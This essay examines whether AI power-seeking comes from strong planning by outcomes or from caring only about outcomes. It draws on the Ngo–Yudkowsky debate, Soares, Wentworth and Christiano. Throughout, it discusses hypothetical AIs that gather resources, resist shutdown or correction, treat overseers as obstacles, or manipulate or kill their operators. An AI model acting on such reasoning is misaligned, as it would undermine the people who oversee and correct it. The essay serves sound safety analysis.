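# Planning by outcomes and valuing outcomes: which one makes an AI seek power?

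## Planning by outcomes and caring about outcomes: the two claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that, for intelligent agents, human or artificial, the same means are useful for many different final goals. These means include resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference. The thesis matters to AI safety because it gives a reason to expect that even an AI with a harmless-looking goal will seek power, which here means acquiring resources, influence or protection from correction beyond what the owners of the task would allow.

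Arguments for the thesis usually draw on two claims about an advanced AI. The first is that it would choose what to do by predicting what each option leads to. The second is that it would ultimately care about how the world ends up. Writers often fail to distinguish them, partly because the word "consequentialist" covers both, but a person can accept either claim and reject the other.

### Choosing a plan by its predicted results

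Outcome search means choosing a plan by predicting what each candidate plan would lead to and scoring the predictions. A chess program is the standard example. Its candidate plans begin with the legal moves in the current position, and a model predicts where each move would lead. The model is easy to write because the rules determine what the board will look like after any move. The program only has to allow for the opponent's best replies, and its own replies to those, as many moves deep as time permits. A scoring rule then gives each predicted position a number. Crude programs add up the value of the surviving pieces, while better ones estimate the chance of winning. The program plays the move that leads to the best score.

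Written generally, with *p* for a plan, *h* for the course of events that follows from it and *S* for the scoring rule, the chosen plan is

$$p^{*} = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(h) \mid p\,]$$

A system that plans by outcomes picks the plan with the highest expected score, weighting each possible course of events by its probability. The scores have to be numbers because predictions are uncertain. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI safety, points out that ranking the outcomes is not enough. Suppose a win at chess scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A sharp attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected score of 0.6, so it beats a quiet line that is certain to draw. But if a draw scores 0.7, as it might for a player who needs only half a point to win the tournament, the quiet line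 is better, even though the ranking of win, draw and loss is the same.

The formula leaves open what *S* depends on. A score may depend only on the end result, as in ordinary chess, where every win counts the same, or it may also depend on how that result comes about. If a chess program lost points for each game it won by running down the opponent's clock, it would still list moves, predict their results and choose among them as before.

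Chess programs are harmless because their models contain only a board. No line of play they examine involves the power cable. Human plans cover more of the world. In Arbital's example, a person makes a good move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, rents a car with the prize money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. An AI that planned this broadly could make predictions about its own hardware, its budget and the people able to switch it off, and could then consider plans that involve them.

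### Ends, means and instrumental convergence

A terminal motivation is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and an instrumental one is something it cares about only as a means to something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they want to be somewhere else and predict that a ticket will get them there, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets. If the trip is cancelled, they no longer want the ticket.

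In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) applied this kind of reasoning to machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and protecting their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation at that conference, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. This definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers.

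Omohundro's main example is a chess-playing robot, which he worked out in more detail in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical value, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot acquires the subgoal of stopping anyone from unplugging it. Extra computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nothing in the utility function counts against hurting people, so Omohundro recommends adding prosocial terms to it. He also recommends laws and enforcement of the kind that human societies already have.

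The thesis owes its usual wording to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. In his statement, there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise the chance of an agent's goal coming about, across a wide range of goals and situations, and this implies that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The first half of that statement concerns what is useful and the second half predicts behaviour, and philosophers dispute whether the one follows from the other. Bostrom discusses five such values:

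- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because a future self with different goals would stop serving them;
- cognitive enhancement;
- better technology;
- resources.

He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

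Bostrom also argues that a modest goal need not produce modest behaviour. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less expected utility than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop unless another action had higher expected utility.

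Arbital gives a more formal version. A class of plans *X*, such as all plans that involve gathering more resources, is instrumentally convergent if, for most goals that could be written down compactly, the best plan an agent could find falls inside *X*. The entry suggests 90% as an arbitrary threshold for "most". Exceptions do not refute a claim of convergence, because it covers only most goals. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without using superconductors will not build superconducting cables, even if other agents find them useful. The definition also requires that the best plan fall inside *X*, so it is not enough for *X* to contain a plan that works. A $20,000 ticket will get someone to San Francisco, but they have no reason to buy it if they can get the same trip for $400.

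Omohundro and Bostrom both use examples of AIs that plan well and value a particular outcome. Omohundro's chess robot is a good planner whose utility function rewards only wins. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Because each AI has both traits, the examples cannot show which one is responsible for the power-seeking. Bostrom treats the two as separable, arguing in the same paper that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

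### Two claims and one word

The search claim is that an AI needs outcome search to do hard tasks well. The motive claim is that the AI ultimately values outcomes and little or nothing else.

Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists what would have to be true before an AI could rationally try to take over. It treats the AI's capacity to plan in pursuit of goals separately from the content of those goals. Much of the literature is less careful about this distinction, largely because of the word "consequentialist".

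Arbital's entry uses "consequentialist" to describe outcome search, in which an agent does *X* because it forecasts that *X* will lead to a preferred outcome *Y*. The definition includes a preference because a search needs something to rank the results, but that preference need not be the agent's ultimate or only concern. A chess program that looks far ahead qualifies, and so does a traveller who goes to the airport only as a means of getting somewhere else. The entry also comes close to making the search claim when it suggests that a machine may have to be consequentialist in some of its internal workings before it is smart enough to be useful.

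In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) uses "consequentialist" to describe a kind of preference. An agent with consequentialist preferences chooses between courses of action by the state of the world after the action is over and, in the central case, long after. A less ambiguous name for these is future-state preferences. Byrnes contrasts them with preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens while the plan is under way. These include conduct preferences, which concern what the agent does, or what happens, while it carries out the plan. In the comments, he explained that he meant the word to describe an agent's final preferences, and that how to act on them is a separate matter for decision theory. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, kept the definition and added that such preferences bring power, because the best way to accomplish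 something ambitious is to want it accomplished, and danger, because of instrumental convergence.

The term "consequentialism" was first used in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. This is a theory of which acts are right, and it doesn't describe how any particular agent thinks or what motivates it. Ethics does have a distinction similar to the one between planning by outcomes and caring about them. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) distinguished consequentialism as a standard of right action from consequentialism as a method of deliberation, and argued that a person could accept the standard without always using the method.

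Because "consequentialist" has so many senses, an argument can switch from one to another partway through. For example, someone might argue that an AI that can do hard things must be a consequentialist, that consequentialists care only about results, and that an agent that cares only about results will gather resources and resist shutdown. The first step is plausible if "consequentialist" means an agent that uses outcome search. The second is true by definition if it means an agent with only future-state preferences. To connect the two steps, the argument has to explain why an agent that uses outcome search must also have only future-state preferences. There may be a good explanation, but the argument as stated doesn't include one.

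### How the claims come apart

All four combinations of search and motive have at least a rough example.

| | Aimed at an outcome and nothing else | Not aimed at outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses outcome search** | A paperclip maximiser | An engineer who plans well but will not cheat |
| **Does not use outcome search** | An animal reflex shaped by past success | An image classifier |

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Arbital lists what people assume when they predict that such a machine would try to make itself smarter. They assume that it can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it does not, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and that it takes the action it predicts will lead to more. Most of these assumptions describe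 a search, while the ranking by paperclips supplies the motive.

Suppose an engineer has to get a diesel car through an emissions test. She correctly predicts that the cheapest way to pass would be software that recognises the test and cleans up the exhaust only while it lasts, but she rejects this because it is cheating. If she refused only for fear of getting caught, she would be weighing one result against another and might belong in the same cell as the paperclip maximiser. She belongs in a different cell if she would still refuse when discovery was impossible. Her scruples don't make her worse at planning, though she will pass fewer tests than a colleague without them. Byrnes gives the real example of the mathematician John von Neumann. Like every human being, he was not a pure consequentialist in Byrnes's sense, yet nobody doubts his ability to plan.

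The reflex fits its column loosely, because it serves an outcome without valuing anything. A rat that has learned a maze can run through a fixed series of turns because those turns led to food before, without predicting where they lead now. Arbital calls such cases pseudoconsequentialist, and includes natural selection and some game-playing programs among them. A program that learned the video game Pong by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded success, may repeat the paddle movements that used to win. The difference from real search appears when circumstances change. Natural selection shaped human desires around reproduction, but it did not immediately adjust those desires when people began to use birth control.

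An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". It does not compare plans or choose the label for what will happen once someone reads it. Its training selected for agreement with labels that people had supplied, which is a property of the output itself and not of its effects on the world.

The disagreement over power-seeking is mostly about the top row of the table, where both agents can plan. The question is whether instrumental convergence follows from the search claim alone, and so applies to every capable planner, or also requires the motive claim. There are four main answers.

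- The danger lies in the search, because a search strong enough to find plans for very hard tasks will tend to find power-seeking plans, whatever the AI wants.
- The two claims are distinct in principle but go together in practice, because an AI able to do hard tasks will also want outcomes.
- A capable planner can be moved by how it acts as well as by results, and its concern for how it acts can keep it from seeking power.
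- Even an AI that does value outcomes need not seek power, because the usefulness of power for many goals does not establish that agents with those goals will pursue it.

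## The view that a strong search for plans is dangerous whatever the AI wants

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held a long written debate about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough search for plans is dangerous in itself, whatever the system doing the searching is like inside, and he explained why in answer to Ngo's particular questions. Two months later, he went over the debate with the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase for anything he had not described that way himself.

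### A search with no mind behind it

Ngo gave the example of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. It does something impressive, but he would call it pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also has to find movements that end with a caught mouse, and it can do so from many different starting positions. It may do little explicit planning. Each time it misses a mouse, parts of its brain adjust slightly, and eventually its habits all tend towards catching mice. Yudkowsky counts this as a crude form of consequentialism, so he uses the word for more than outcome search. He thinks that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is partly why humans have spaceships.

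Ngo then asked whether writing a poem counts as planning if the poet looks only a few words ahead but the finished poem is highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that people who want to understand the danger should ignore such details, because "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once it is strong enough.

Yudkowsky used to tell people to picture a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no mind, so it has no beliefs or feelings about paperclips. But if one possible output would result in tiny machines that kill the programmers, and more paperclips would exist afterwards, the time machine would emit that output. Yudkowsky concluded that convergent means are facts about the world. Whether killing the programmers leads to more paperclips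 does not depend on the psychology of whatever is looking for paperclips.

Yudkowsky chose a time machine partly because people tend to imagine a superintelligence making the mistakes a character in a story would make. A real superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, which could pick winning tickets in a truly random lottery. Still, if a human can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, he expects a superintelligence to get at least that many.

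The idea came from an unpublished story he wrote about time travel, in which history had to be consistent with itself. Events had to produce a traveller who would go back and set off those same events. The people who built the time machine died, because if they had lived they would have stopped the trip.

Ngo recognised a similar device from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Outcome Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If *P(o)* is the ordinary probability of outcome *o* and *r(o)* is its reset probability, the chance that the user ends up seeing *o* is

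$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,(1-r(o'))}$$

For a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the essay, a man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building. He sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and futures in which he presses it are almost certain to be reset. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The pump has no mind, but it has blocked its own correction because the futures that survive are mostly ones in which nobody presses the button.

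Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in May 2024 to correct a misreading. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, and it does not claim that an AI would be unable to understand those values.

The two devices are a good answer to the claim that software cannot seek power because it has no desires. But each device still has part of what the motive claim is about, a scoring rule that depends only on results. One rule counts paperclips, and the other uses the mother's position and the state of the button. The formula for the pump cannot be applied until someone has chosen *r*. The examples therefore show that a powerful search with this kind of score will find convergent means even if nothing inside it cares about anything. They leave open whether every powerful search must have such a score.

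### Whether a planner could avoid being consequentialist

Ngo suggested an AI that makes excellent plans but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the AI would use to select the plans. He said that if the AI were designing nanomachines, having a person retype its DNA sequences into an email to the laboratory would not obviously be safer than letting the AI send them itself. Ngo returned to the visual cortex, which identifies objects without choosing its answers based on what those answers would cause, and asked why a planner couldn't produce plans in the same way.

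Yudkowsky had two replies. First, if people train the system by approving or rejecting its plans, they select for plans that have a particular consequence, namely that people approve. Second, even if training avoids this problem and the system produces exactly the plans that people asked for, following those plans still leads to outcomes that score highly on some measure. He therefore compared a non-consequentialist planner to "nonwet water", since in his view the work itself is consequentialist, whatever does it. As for plans that do not lead to high-scoring outcomes, he said that a person who had no use for good outcomes might as well lie on the ground twitching at random. Anyone who prefers a different result is already steering towards an outcome.

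This is close to true by definition, since a plan is a proposal for getting somewhere. It supports the search claim. It gives less support to the idea that a planner must rank its plans by results alone. The engineer who will not cheat on an emissions test is also looking for a path to a result, and she rejects some of the paths that get there. (Earlier in the debate the two men had argued about rule books and obedience, which bear on her case.)

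In his notes on the debate, Soares tried to explain why good plans would lead to resistance. He summed up one of Yudkowsky's points as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". His example is a plan to gain wealth and acclaim by founding a start-up. Most such plans fail, so one that succeeded almost every time, whatever the competition did, would have to include ways of noticing and getting round obstacles, perhaps with superhumanly good analysis of competitors' weak points. Soares thinks such a plan would be frightening whoever or whatever wrote it.

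He compared it to a laser aimed at a small and distant target. To reach the target in all conditions, the plan has to refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like fog, because they scatter the beam, and people who change its aims are like mirrors. The designers want a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except theirs. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy for why he thinks it is hard to make a powerful planner corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating the people who would do it. He recalled a workshop where people spent several days proposing designs for a system that would allow a shutdown without steering anyone into ordering one, and every proposal failed.

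The analogy gives a reason for resistance that does not depend on a special attachment to survival. But Soares granted that someone who understood minds deeply enough could build one whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, such as overcoming a shutdown. He and Yudkowsky were describing what they expect by default. Soares also noted that the theorems behind this picture do not determine where the laser points, which Shah emphasized. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require this kind of reasoning and that it is a major source of danger, but he thought it dangerous only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He saw a real chance that it would be aimed well enough to avoid catastrophe without much special effort.

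### A planner that only solves hypothetical problems

Ngo still thought that writing a plan that would reach a goal differs from trying to reach it. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. For example, someone might ask it how a castaway on an invented island could reach the mainland. The plan would work for such a castaway, but the system is not trying to get anyone off an island. In his later summary, Ngo wrote that a system like this does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. A consequentialist would also use that reasoning to choose its own actions, including what to write.

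Yudkowsky accepted that the description of the system was coherent and that the system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he had two reservations. The first was that training might not produce such a system. Natural selection for reproductive success did not produce animals that explicitly pursue it, and training on hypothetical problems might likewise produce a system that cares about more than hypothetical problems. The second was that a text that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers.

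Yudkowsky then asked readers to imagine giving the same planner, unchanged, a description of the real world as its next hypothetical. It would now produce powerful plans for the real world. Since the planner had gained no new drive or concern, he concluded that the danger came from the structure of planning, not from an inner property of caring about reality.

Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference, because the planner describes plans and a more alarming AI would carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" away from the alarming version, so it was likely to be alarming in many ways itself.

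The pseudonymous writer Veedrac built a story around almost exactly that command in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). A researcher has a language model that is very good at answering questions but has no wants, has no memory between answers and cannot think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. The researcher asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. In the story's worst case, the program rewrites itself until it has become a large, coordinated and ruthless paperclip-seeking system. This happens without the model wanting it, because the model is good at finding effective answers and an agent is one. Veedrac attributes the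 danger to being very good at general tasks, and distinguishes this from Yudkowsky's emphasis on search. One commenter objected that the post treats agency and optimisation power as independent, which the commenter considered false on any reasonable definition of the two.

Both the exercise and the story show that a system can contribute to a disaster without any motive of its own, but they are less clear about who or what is seeking power. Yudkowsky's planner receives its goal and situation from outside, and somebody has to act on what it writes. Veedrac's researcher supplies the paperclip goal and, in the bad ending, runs the code. Changing the input leaves the planner's internals the same, but it changes the whole arrangement by adding a real goal and a way of acting on it. Yudkowsky's concession is therefore important, because if a planner confined to hypothetical problems is even modestly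 safer, the danger does not depend only on the strength of the search.

Ngo suggested that training might allow only short, high-level plans, which would leave little room for anything that worked against the people following them. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. Its output is high-level and safe, but useless. He thought the danger depended on how hard the AI had to work to find the plan. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the solution. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed the thought.

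He told Shah much the same in November. He said that leaving humans to execute the plans doesn't improve matters much if the plans are powerful enough to save the world, and that if the plans are too weak to have large effects, the AI makes no more strategic difference than a rock. He also rejected a sentence in Shah's draft that had him saying the optimisation behind a plan is dangerous even if no "agent" wanted the goal. He found the notion confused and would have preferred to drop the word "agent".

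Shah was more hopeful about a middle range of intelligence. If an AI only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people following it to see where it leads. So an AI would have to be more intelligent to be deadly. Shah thought such measures might work until AI could do something that made the world secure.

### Counting the plans that would work

Another version of the view does without the planner and considers only the plans. Raymond Arnold sets it out in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a loosely paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth's argument, as Arnold retells it, has three steps:

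1. Most plans do not work at all.
2. Most of those that might work involve outcome search and the acquisition of resources, because these are simple and effective ways to get hard things done.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to contain a lot of extra information to respect them.

The plans on the list don't choose or act. Someone could build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and make it as honest and easy to inspect as possible. If they asked it for a plan to cure cancer, they would still probably get one of the hostile plans. They could read each plan and throw out the bad ones, but Arnold doubts they could always tell which were bad, and they would have to read a great many before they reached a good one.

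In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth gives an example of how inspection could fail. A person asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works and spreads around the world. The person never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered truthfully that it could. The danger is serious and involves no malice, but the model doesn't acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The example therefore supports the claim that strong search is dangerous, but not instrumental convergence.

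The counting argument depends on what "most plans" means. One commenter on Arnold's post noted that a finite set of plans would leave out the very long ones, while an infinite set has no "most" until someone decides how much weight each plan gets. For every short plan to build a powerful optimiser and give it the problem, there is a long plan that lists the steps the optimiser would have taken, so the argument is about plans that are short to describe.

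Suppose a plan gets half as much weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. If a humane way of getting resources takes *k* more bits to specify than a ruthless one, the humane plan gets 2^−*k* times the weight, or about one millionth when *k* is 20. This seems a fair description of the Outcome Pump, which has no information about people, but a poor one of an AI trained on human writing, where plans for curing cancer mostly involve drugs and clinical trials. Such an AI may already have most of the extra information, so the humane plan may take only a few more bits to specify. Wentworth's side could reply that imitating human plans will not produce a cure that has eluded humans, and that training the AI to find plans that work better could change the weights again. Having information about what people value also doesn't ensure that the search uses it. These objections depend on how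 particular systems are trained, so a count of all possible plans cannot settle them.

The weights also depend on what the AI can output. Another commenter compared two oracles trying to cure cancer. The first can only propose a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient. A mixture containing tiny robots that seized power and then researched a cure would count as a solution, but it needs so many coordinated parts that it must be very rare. A failed mixture is far more likely to be one that kills the patient along with the cancer. The second oracle writes a program to run on a server. That program has to gain some influence over the outside world before it can treat anyone, so further power-seeking is a much smaller step. The commenter expected commercial pressure towards the second kind, because there is so much money in AI that can act broadly.

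It is also unclear how much the rarity of good plans matters. One commenter doubted that it does, arguing that picking one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information and picking one in ten billion takes about 33, which is not much harder if the developers have any way of telling good plans from bad. A critic replied that if each plan takes ten hours to judge, examining a hundred million of them would take about 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that people don't need to wait for a perfect example. Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, so the robot could improve even when both attempts failed.

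A third commenter pointed out that the judge could make errors. Suppose it mistakenly passes one in a million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans will pass for each harmful one. If there are 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, 10^44 harmful plans will pass for each good one. Repeated checks would help only if they do not all miss the same things.

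Soares gave a reason to expect agents in the plans without relying on a count. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan for a hard task in advance. In biological research, for example, every experiment could come out in several ways and each result might call for a new theory, so a plan that covered every branch would be impossibly long. An oracle facing such a task would have to do one of four things: report that it had found no plan, run out of time or memory, propose running a reasoning system that can respond to events, or ask for constant updates and issue instructions one at a time. People would need to make the reasoning system safe in the third case and the oracle safe in the fourth. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough. This argument seems stronger than the counting argument,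 though it gives a reason to expect capable reasoners in the plan, not specifically hostile ones.

### Ngo's ladder of tasks

Ngo replied to Arnold's post by putting other tasks in place of curing cancer:

1. beat a grandmaster at chess
2. write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
3. solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics
4. found a billion-dollar company
5. cure cancer
6. found a ten-trillion-dollar company
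7. take over the USA
8. solve the alignment problem
9. take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure in every case, but it plainly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo thought that it very probably failed for the poem, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. He was willing to suppose that it succeeds for the galaxy. This leaves open why curing cancer should count as dangerous. Humans need a lot of initiative and long-term planning to make progress on cancer, but they are badly designed for many kinds of abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. A less agent-like machine might beat them at cancer research too. Ngo also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky draws the line at a point that most people cannot reach but Einstein could.

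One reply was that the danger rises with a task's difficulty and with how much it involves the outside world. Running a company is hard and involves the outside world, whereas proving the Riemann hypothesis is only hard. Ngo thought this sensible, but it did not tell him why danger should begin with AIs that can do tasks of that difficulty, rather than tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Someone else suggested that running a company with strong competitors would be over the line, because an AI that can outwit its rivals is close to realising that it can outwit people in general.

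Others argued that even chess is safe only because programmers can describe all the permitted moves, and that a general AI told to win a game might drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. For that reason, he thought, we can learn very little from its behaviour about the first AI able to do a given task, which might be much less agentic. Humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, he argued, because evolution had shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths and do groundbreaking science while still being comparatively bad at taking over.

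He had asked Yudkowsky a similar question in September, about what separates a human-level chess player from a human-level coloniser of galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no simple answer, but that part of it was generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. A beaver's dam-building abilities are specialised and not much use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought an AI might conceivably design nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, without understanding people well enough to manipulate them, but he did not expect this by default. He compared it to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is possible in principle, though the first AI that training produces that can drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too.

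When Ngo paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" to search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He was predicting which designs training would reach first, so his case is more modest than the time machine suggests. The time machine shows what a strong enough search would find if it scored only results. The red-car example adds a prediction about how training works, and the people who drew the line at different points on Ngo's ladder were largely disagreeing about that prediction.

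## The view that an AI able to do hard tasks will also want outcomes

Yudkowsky's time machine finds dangerous plans without wanting anything. Wanting does matter in a separate argument by Nate Soares. He argues that an AI able to complete long and difficult tasks will behave as though it wants things, because behaving that way is a large part of completing such tasks.

Soares set out this view in November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. Critics had pointed out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did not seem to want much, and asked when the people who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models of the time were also bad at "long-horizon" tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing.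 He considers seeming to want little and being bad at these tasks more or less the same fact, and thinks an AI that mastered them without coming to want more would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

Steven Byrnes, reviewing the post in December 2024, called this a duality. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to reach distant goals on their own. This disappoints investors who hope for an AI that can found and run a company, and many people are working to change it.

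### How obstacles lead to wants

Soares's argument has three steps:

1. A long task in the real world means getting a complicated situation into a particular state that is hard to reach, and things will go wrong on the way that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed, the AI has to get past each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every setback sent it off after something new, it would rarely finish what it started.
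3. An AI that keeps returning to its target brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is what Soares means by wanting an outcome in the behaviourist sense.

The definition concerns only behaviour, and Soares makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of a blender. Nobody would say it wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside.

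Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and chess programs already have some of it, because a strong one can steer the board to checkmate from a great many positions, however its opponent moves. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, describes the chess program Stockfish as changing its plans at once when its opponent interferes with them, but never going easy out of fairness or mercy.

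The definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by wanting. An AI can meet it without valuing the outcome for its own sake, choosing the outcome itself, or caring about the same outcome tomorrow.

Soares calls his point almost tautological because being good at a hard task means reaching its target reliably despite obstacles, which is nearly the same as wanting the target in the behaviourist sense. People can still dispute whether long tasks really present obstacles that nobody could plan for, and which part of a system overcomes them. MIRI's version goes slightly further, saying that an AI needs both general skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles and a separate disposition to carry on without getting distracted or losing motivation. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same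 prediction and also defines wanting by behaviour.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that although the AI has to pursue some target, it need not be the one its developers trained it to reach. He too cites birth control, which showed that humans had wanted a jumble of things, such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, rather than descendants as such. He expects an AI to want a similar jumble. If the developers discover this only after the AI has become very good at getting around obstacles, he thinks their attempt to shut it down will be another obstacle. In MIRI's example, an AI has to move a ball up a hill, and a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

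The argument that an AI which overcomes obstacles will also resist shutdown needs a further assumption, which is easier to see if the definition of wanting mentions circumstances. Say that an AI wants an outcome over a set of circumstances *C* if it brings about the outcome in nearly all of them. An AI that is competent at a task wants the target over the circumstances the task presents, such as late deliveries or code that does not run. It will resist shutdown only if *C* also includes people trying to switch it off. Stockfish's *C* includes only positions on the board, so it overcomes its opponent's defences but does not try to stop anyone from switching it off.

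Katja Grace makes the general point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. People will often interrupt an AI that runs projects among them, so its range will probably be wider than Stockfish's. How much wider depends on how the AI was built and trained, so it can't be inferred from the near-tautology.

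### Whether the model does the wanting

In a reply to the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful AIs are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and doing long tasks. He argued that language models were already getting better at longer tasks, so if they still didn't seem to want much, that should count as evidence against a strong connection. He also asked Soares to name a task that an AI could not do until it wanted things. Christiano suspected that Soares would pick something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

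Another commenter offered an earlier prediction by Soares as an answer. It concerned what a model trained only on text from before 1990 would say if asked what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to arrive at the indirect proposals later researchers made, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. But he had said this tested the relevant ability only tangentially. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure where the line falls. They write in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that it is hard to be sure whether curing cancer would require a driven AI, but they are more confident that curing ageing would.

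Christiano's main objection was that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. To find out whether it wants X, he suggested asking it the same question about Y. If it still steers towards X, it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk. If it gives equally good advice about Y, it may just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

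A system of this kind could complete a long task, such as making a small company profitable within six months. An ordinary program sends a language model a description of the company's position, requests the best next action, carries it out, and repeats this with the results included. When a supplier goes bankrupt, the program includes that in the next prompt and the model suggests another supplier. If the company reaches its target despite every setback, the program and the model together want the profit in the behaviourist sense. But the target is written in the program. Given a different prompt, the same model would help just as readily to give the company's money away.

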